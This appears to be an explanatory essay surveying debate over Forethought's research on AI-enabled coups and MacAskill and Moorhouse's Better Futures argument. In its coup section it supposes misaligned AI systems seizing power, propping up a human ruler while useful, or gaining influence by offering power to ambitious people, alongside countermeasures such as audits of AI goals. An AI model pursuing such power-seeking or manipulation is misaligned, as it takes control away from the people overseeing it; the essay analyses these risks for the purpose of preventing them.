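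When asked about the United States, Davidson put the chance of a coup at 10%, the same as his rough estimate for AI takeover, and called the figure "very made up". It depends heavily on his assumptions. He supposed that a coup needed two steps with a 40% chance each, which gives 16%, and then wondered whether to add together the chances of a coup by a company and one by a head of state. If each had a 16% chance and they were independent, the total would be 29%. Another uncertain step at 40% would reduce that total to 12%. The estimate suggests that Davidson takes the danger seriously, but it is too uncertain to support ranking coups against AI takeover.

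### AI that obeys the law

Forethought's proposed rules against helping with coups include a requirement that AI systems follow the law. Filan worried that this could make states too stable. The United States exists because some British colonies broke away illegally, and people under an authoritarian government might have good reason to do the same. The law is also often unclear. As a deliberately silly example, Filan said he was only 90% sure that the US Air Force is constitutional, since the Constitution provides for an army and a navy but does not mention an air force.

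Davidson had assumed that a sensible, flexible version of the rule would leave enough room for change. He conceded that it might not, and that he hadn't thought much about how often breaking the law has done good. He added that once a government has automated its army, the software will determine whom the army supports in a constitutional crisis, whether or not anyone made that choice carefully. He suggested that AI could act on its best prediction of how Supreme Court judges would rule in good faith. Filan wondered about designing AI to favour pluralism instead, but said he hadn't thought through how that might go wrong.

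Law-abiding AI would also fail to stop some of the coups that worry Davidson most. He says leaders who dismantle a democracy often do it partly by changing the law and filling the courts with loyalists. An AI system that followed only the law could go along with every lawful step. Forethought's proposals to divide control therefore matter more than its proposal for law-abiding AI. It recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and that no one person be able to direct enough of it to stage a coup.

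### Would preventing coups make AI takeover more likely?

Forethought claimed in its announcement that human takeover is neglected enough to be worth working on even if it would be only a tenth as bad as AI takeover. A commenter on the Alignment Forum objected that a human takeover might end the competition that makes AI takeover likely, in which case it could be the best thing that could happen. According to another comment, if a human takeover loses 10% of the future's value and an AI takeover loses all of it, a human takeover that prevents an AI takeover is an improvement whenever the chance of AI takeover is above 10%.

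Finnveden, one of the report's authors, called this a good point but doubted that coups would happen in the situations where they might help. A plotter has to trust AI to seize power and can't easily use other people to control it, because most people oppose the plot. If the AI hands over power anyway, alignment was probably going well and an AI takeover was unlikely. If the chance of AI takeover is 30% overall but only 5% in cases where a human coup would succeed, the coup sacrifices 10% of the future's value to avoid an expected loss of 5%.

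Another participant drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same event, arguing that a world that lets someone seize the United States has probably neglected basic precautions against misaligned AI too. The participant added that misaligned systems might keep a human ruler in place for as long as it suited them. Finnveden agreed that this could happen, and said it was partly a matter of definition whether to count it as a human or an AI takeover.

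On either account, the case for tolerating a human takeover is weak. A coup isn't needed if alignment is going well, and it probably won't prevent an AI takeover if alignment is going badly. It could help only in intermediate cases, where today's AI is reliable enough to obey one ruler but continued competition would produce something worse. Nobody in the thread gave a reason to think such cases are common.

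Most measures against coups are also measures against AI takeover. A reply in the thread listed audits of AI systems' actual goals, security against tampering with those systems, transparency about how companies use large amounts of compute, and clear rules for AI in government and the military. Limits on human ambition could also help, since a misaligned system might gain influence by offering power to people who want it.

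The main conflict is over whether to merge AI development into a single national project. The reply's author guessed that this would reduce the risk of misalignment but make a coup more likely. Davidson told Filan much the same. He thought several well-regulated projects would guard best against coups, but that existing safeguards were so poor that a carefully designed single project could still be an improvement.

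Another commenter worried that leaders who believe the warnings might put their own allies in charge of AI companies or race harder against China. But Forethought suggested that people unmoved by talk of misalignment might accept a slowdown in AI development to prevent coups, and a reader in the thread thought the public would find that reason easier to grasp. If they are right, concern about coups, one of the challenges Colbourn wants people to set aside, could win support for a slowdown, the policy he wants most.

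## Objections to the Better Futures argument

In the Better Futures essays, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that even if humanity avoids extinction and AI takeover, the future will probably be worth only a small fraction of what it could have been. There is little criticism of this argument, and almost all of it is in forum comments. Some are only a paragraph long, and many of the replies are just as brief. MacAskill himself raised the most damaging objection, that nobody knows whether people today can do much to improve the long-term future.

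### Survival times value

The argument multiplies the chance that humanity survives this century by the value of the future if it does. MacAskill (2026) calls these S (Surviving) and F (Flourishing) in *Supplement*. Forethought notes that if S is 0.8 and F is 0.1, raising F to 0.125 would do as much good as eliminating all risk to survival. The first three rows below use Forethought's figures, and the last two apply the formula to someone who puts the probability of AI takeover at 60% or 90%.

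| S | F | Gain from certain survival | Gain from the best possible F | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1 |

MacAskill (2025) announced the series in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, where he conceded that the argument fails for anyone who thinks catastrophe very likely. Seth Herd, who works full-time on AI alignment, objected in the comments that the argument requires the risk of catastrophe to be below 10%, which he thought nobody could defend after studying the problem. Another commenter, Ben West, answered that it only requires survival to be closer to its ceiling than Flourishing is. West was right, because if Flourishing is at 10% of its ceiling, it is the larger problem until the chance of survival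 falls to 10%. But the larger problem isn't necessarily the better one to work on. At a 40% chance of survival, survival work would still be the better choice if it were more than six times as tractable.

The commenter JackM argued that surviving this century isn't enough, because humanity could still go extinct later. MacAskill replied that later risks reduce the value of both kinds of work equally, so they don't affect the comparison. This holds only if nobody can reduce the later risks, which he assumes for simplicity. He expects any work that could reduce them to look more like work on Flourishing, such as making human decisions wiser. Another commenter, Arepo, countered that settlements on other planets could make extinction much less likely without making anyone wiser.

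MacAskill also argues that S and F are linked, because a world that needs saving from catastrophe is probably badly run, so its future is worth less than average. A commenter, Larks, doubted this because competition causes much of the danger from AI but has also driven much of human progress. West added that his estimate of the risk depends largely on how hard alignment is, which has little to do with how good a society is. MacAskill answered that if someone's work prevented a catastrophe, the world would not have prevented it without them. But that is only weak evidence that the world is badly run, since even a well-run world could fail at a hard technical problem. MacAskill called the point "a bit of a throwaway argument".

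### Are the best futures a narrow target?

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people, with no war and very little suffering among animals or digital minds. They argue that even this could miss most of the value available, for example because it is far too small or because its people have the wrong idea of what makes a life go well.

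"Better Futures" illustrates the danger with a toy model in which the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5, but the average future is worth only about 0.03. Only one future in a thousand is worth more than about 0.48.

The model shows how one flaw could ruin an otherwise good future, but it is poor evidence that this is likely. The average future would be worth 0.25 with two factors and about 0.001 with ten, and nobody knows the right number. The result also depends on the factors being independent. If all five were perfectly correlated, the average would be 1/6, more than five times the average for independent factors. That is an extreme case, but a society that reasons well about one moral question may well do the same for others.

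MacAskill and Moorhouse's more systematic argument compares how different moral views measure value. On some views, value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the possible value. Other views cap how much good humanity can add. Size matters less on these views, but some are extremely sensitive to suffering. Suppose that good and bad things count separately, with equal caps, and that a common-sense utopia around one star gets at least halfway to the cap on good. A civilisation spread across all 10^22 reachable stars would then be less than half as good as possible if one part in 10^22 of it were bad. A near-best future is easy to reach only on a narrow range of views, which MacAskill and Moorhouse find implausible.

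The argument's weak point is how it measures value. Better Futures counts a future as less than half as good as the best if a coin toss between the best future and extinction would be preferable to it. It accepts that this means preferring a 60% chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, to a guarantee of any one of many futures that seem truly wonderful. It acknowledges that this isn't intuitive, and many people would refuse the gamble. Someone who would rather have a guaranteed common-sense utopia values it at least 60% as highly as the best future. If that person also expects survival to lead to something about that good, then in the worked example the problem of falling short of the best future is less than 3 times as large as the risk of not surviving, rather than 36 times.

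One reader of Forethought's launch post thought the people living in a future should judge how good it is, since they will be much smarter than anyone today. On this view, a stable world whose inhabitants approve of it has probably succeeded. But MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people might engineer themselves or their children to be satisfied with mediocre lives, which the reader's test would count as a success.

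### Futures that are worse than extinction

The model mainly measures how much good humanity might miss, but some futures could contain more suffering than happiness. JackM wrote that this could happen if humanity never solves wild animal suffering, or if it creates digital minds that suffer. MacAskill expects wild animals to matter little because digital minds could vastly outnumber them, given that the sun produces about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. Having that many digital minds would also make their possible suffering a more serious concern.

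In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* of April 2026, a commenter argued that our descendants will probably be so different from us that we should expect the future to be neutral on average. The commenter also complained that the series assumes a positive future. Moorhouse agreed that it doesn't discuss negative futures, but said he and MacAskill left them out to keep the argument focused, and neither dismiss them nor think them very unlikely. He added that it is coherent to expect good things from very different descendants if you trust the processes that shape their values.

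Moorhouse is right that being different from us doesn't make our descendants' lives neutral. But if the commenter were correct, that would weaken the case for survival more than the case for Flourishing (F). With F at zero, certain survival would add nothing, while improving the futures in which we survive could add as much as 0.8.

The omission matters more when deciding what work to do. In a footnote, Forethought gives MacAskill's tentative estimate that suffering should count for 4 to 10 times as much as happiness. At a weight of 10, about a 1% chance of a future with as much suffering as the best future has happiness would cancel out an average value of 10% of the best future's. At a weight of 4, the chance would have to be about 2.4%. MacAskill suspects, though he says he is far from certain, that increasing the good is still the higher priority, because he expects people to create bad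 things less often than they miss chances to create good ones, and thinks the worst futures are hard to prevent.

In *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"*, written before the Better Futures series appeared, Magnus Vinding raised a more basic objection to MacAskill's earlier book *What We Owe the Future*. He complained that MacAskill never asks in the book whether any amount of good can outweigh extreme suffering. If none can, no realistic weight on suffering is high enough, and preventing the worst futures takes priority over improving the good ones. MacAskill now says that preventing astronomical suffering might be the top priority on some values, but he does not argue for this himself.

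### Will people find the target anyway?

A narrow target may not be hard to hit if people aim at it. But in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that people will come to agree on what is good and then pursue it. If there are objective moral truths, they are likely to seem strange, and people who learn them may not want to act on them. If there aren't, people who start from different values have no reason to end up with exactly the same ones.

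Wealth may not help much either. People who have everything they want for themselves might spend the rest on doing good, but today's billionaires give away only about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of what their fortunes could earn.

"Convergence and Compromise" considers a mixture of partial agreement and trade more promising. If most people wanted a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way, while a minority wanted the greatest possible total of happiness across the universe, the majority could keep the Milky Way and let the minority have every other galaxy. Both would get nearly everything they wanted. However, threats could ruin such bargains if some groups gained power by promising to destroy what others value.

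As MacAskill has thought about these arguments, his estimate of F has gone from below 1% to close to 10%, and he now puts it at 5% to 10%. If the chance of survival is 80%, Flourishing is 396 times as large a problem as survival when F is 1%, and 36 times as large when F is 10%. Flourishing is the larger problem at all of these estimates, but such large changes show that the estimate is a personal judgement.

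If no moral view is objectively correct, one group's better future may be another's worse one, so some work on Flourishing becomes a contest over whose values win. Work on survival mostly avoids this because nearly everyone wants to survive. MacAskill's answer is to aim for "viatopia", a society with little existential risk, many moral views and reflective decision-making, from which people could find their own way to a near-best future. This would avoid imposing one ideal on everybody, but it relies on reflection and bargaining, which he and Moorhouse argue will not reliably lead to a near-best future.

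In the April discussion, a reader called Rafael asked why anyone should aim for a target they will probably miss. He compared society to a ship in uncharted water and suggested improving the ship so that it reliably moves towards better places, rather than sailing for one small island. Moorhouse replied that he did not recommend whatever plan gives the highest chance of a great future, since that might mean giving one person all the power and hoping for the best. He hoped that aiming high and making steady improvements would usually call for similar actions, such as preventing the concentration of power.

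MacAskill had been less sure about that example when he answered Larks in 2025. He said that if value grows in proportion to resources, a real chance of a near-best future is better than a guaranteed acceptable one, which weakens the case against autocracy beyond our solar system. By that reasoning, a dictator with a 15% chance of creating the best future would be preferable to a free society certain to achieve 10% of its value. MacAskill said he felt torn and shared the usual presumption in favour of liberal democracy. His and Moorhouse's doubts about moral agreement are a reason to think the dictator's chances would be low. Even so, part of the case for Better Futures is in tension with Forethought's work on preventing coups.

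### Can anyone predict the effects?

The fourth essay, *Persistent Path-Dependence*, argues that some events this century could have effects as lasting as extinction. For example, the first people to settle space may claim almost all the resources humanity will ever have, and AI could help those in power stay there. The commenter lilly asked why work on the long-term future looks so different from ordinary charity, such as developing vaccines. JackM replied that longtermists are unsure how saving or improving lives now would affect the far future, so they look for decisions that could lock in institutions or values.

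James Brobin, who also wrote *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, found the series surprisingly robust but too speculative. He doubted that anyone could predict how today's actions would shape the world after an intelligence explosion, because nobody is very sure what that world will look like. For example, a space treaty signed now could do harm if a superintelligence would have helped people write a better one later. Brobin accepted much of the argument that today's actions could have lasting effects, but saw no evidence that anyone could tell whether those effects would be good or bad.

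If a lasting change has a 55% chance of doing good and a 45% chance of doing equal harm, its expected benefit is a tenth of what it would be if success were certain. At even odds, the expected benefit is zero, however long the effects last. But some changes are easier to judge than others. Preventing a permanent dictatorship is more likely to do good than choosing rules for owning distant galaxies, because it lets later generations correct mistakes.

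Moorhouse made a different defence when a commenter in the April thread doubted that any action could matter for millions of years. He was not certain that one could, but thought it plausible enough to affect priorities. He also said that longtermism rarely decides what he thinks Forethought should work on, since most of the organisation's subjects could matter enormously within our lifetimes. This second point defends much of Forethought's work against Brobin's objection, but does not support the claim that Flourishing is as high a priority as survival.

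### Is there useful work to do now?

MacAskill calls doubts about tractability the strongest argument against the series. His list of promising work includes preventing concentrations of power, giving AI good values that it can reflect on, and planning for space governance and the rights of digital minds. He points out that AI safety and pandemic protection also looked hopeless a decade ago, until people put effort into them. A reader of Forethought's newsletter questioned whether that effort has made people any safer from AI. The objection is fair, because a field can attract researchers and money without reducing the danger. Even if one field did become tractable, that would be weak evidence about how many others could.

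West thought it hard to find any action that would reliably make the future better. Giving digital minds rights, for example, might protect them from abuse but could also cause humans to lose control. He thought preventing extinction was often among the safest options. MacAskill agreed that particular attempts to promote Flourishing might easily backfire.

MacAskill also claims that Flourishing is more neglected, because people badly want to survive. He argues that Americans would collectively pay more than $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 percentage point chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone, so the risk could be high only if people were badly failing to act in their own interest. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that such failures are normal whenever a problem requires foresight. David Mathers added that the risk might be high even without them, because one company's restraint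 achieves little if its rivals carry on, so each may take risks that all of them would prefer to avoid.

The longest exchange about practical work in April was about when to pause AI development. In *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, one participant argued that anyone as pessimistic about the default future as MacAskill should want a pause immediately, to give researchers time to work out how AI could become good at philosophy and to persuade companies to consider building AI that wants to do good. Another participant thought a pause could be ten times as useful once AI could help with these problems.

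The first participant answered that AI might improve more slowly at philosophy than at mathematics or coding, because philosophy offers few quick ways to check an answer. By the time of a later pause, the participant said, AI might be better at making bad arguments persuasive than at finding good ones. The second agreed that AI wouldn't help if it couldn't do philosophy properly, but thought AI had been fairly good at philosophy so far. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to become better at moral reasoning than any human. For their purposes, this would have to happen before people make the decisions that are hardest to reverse.
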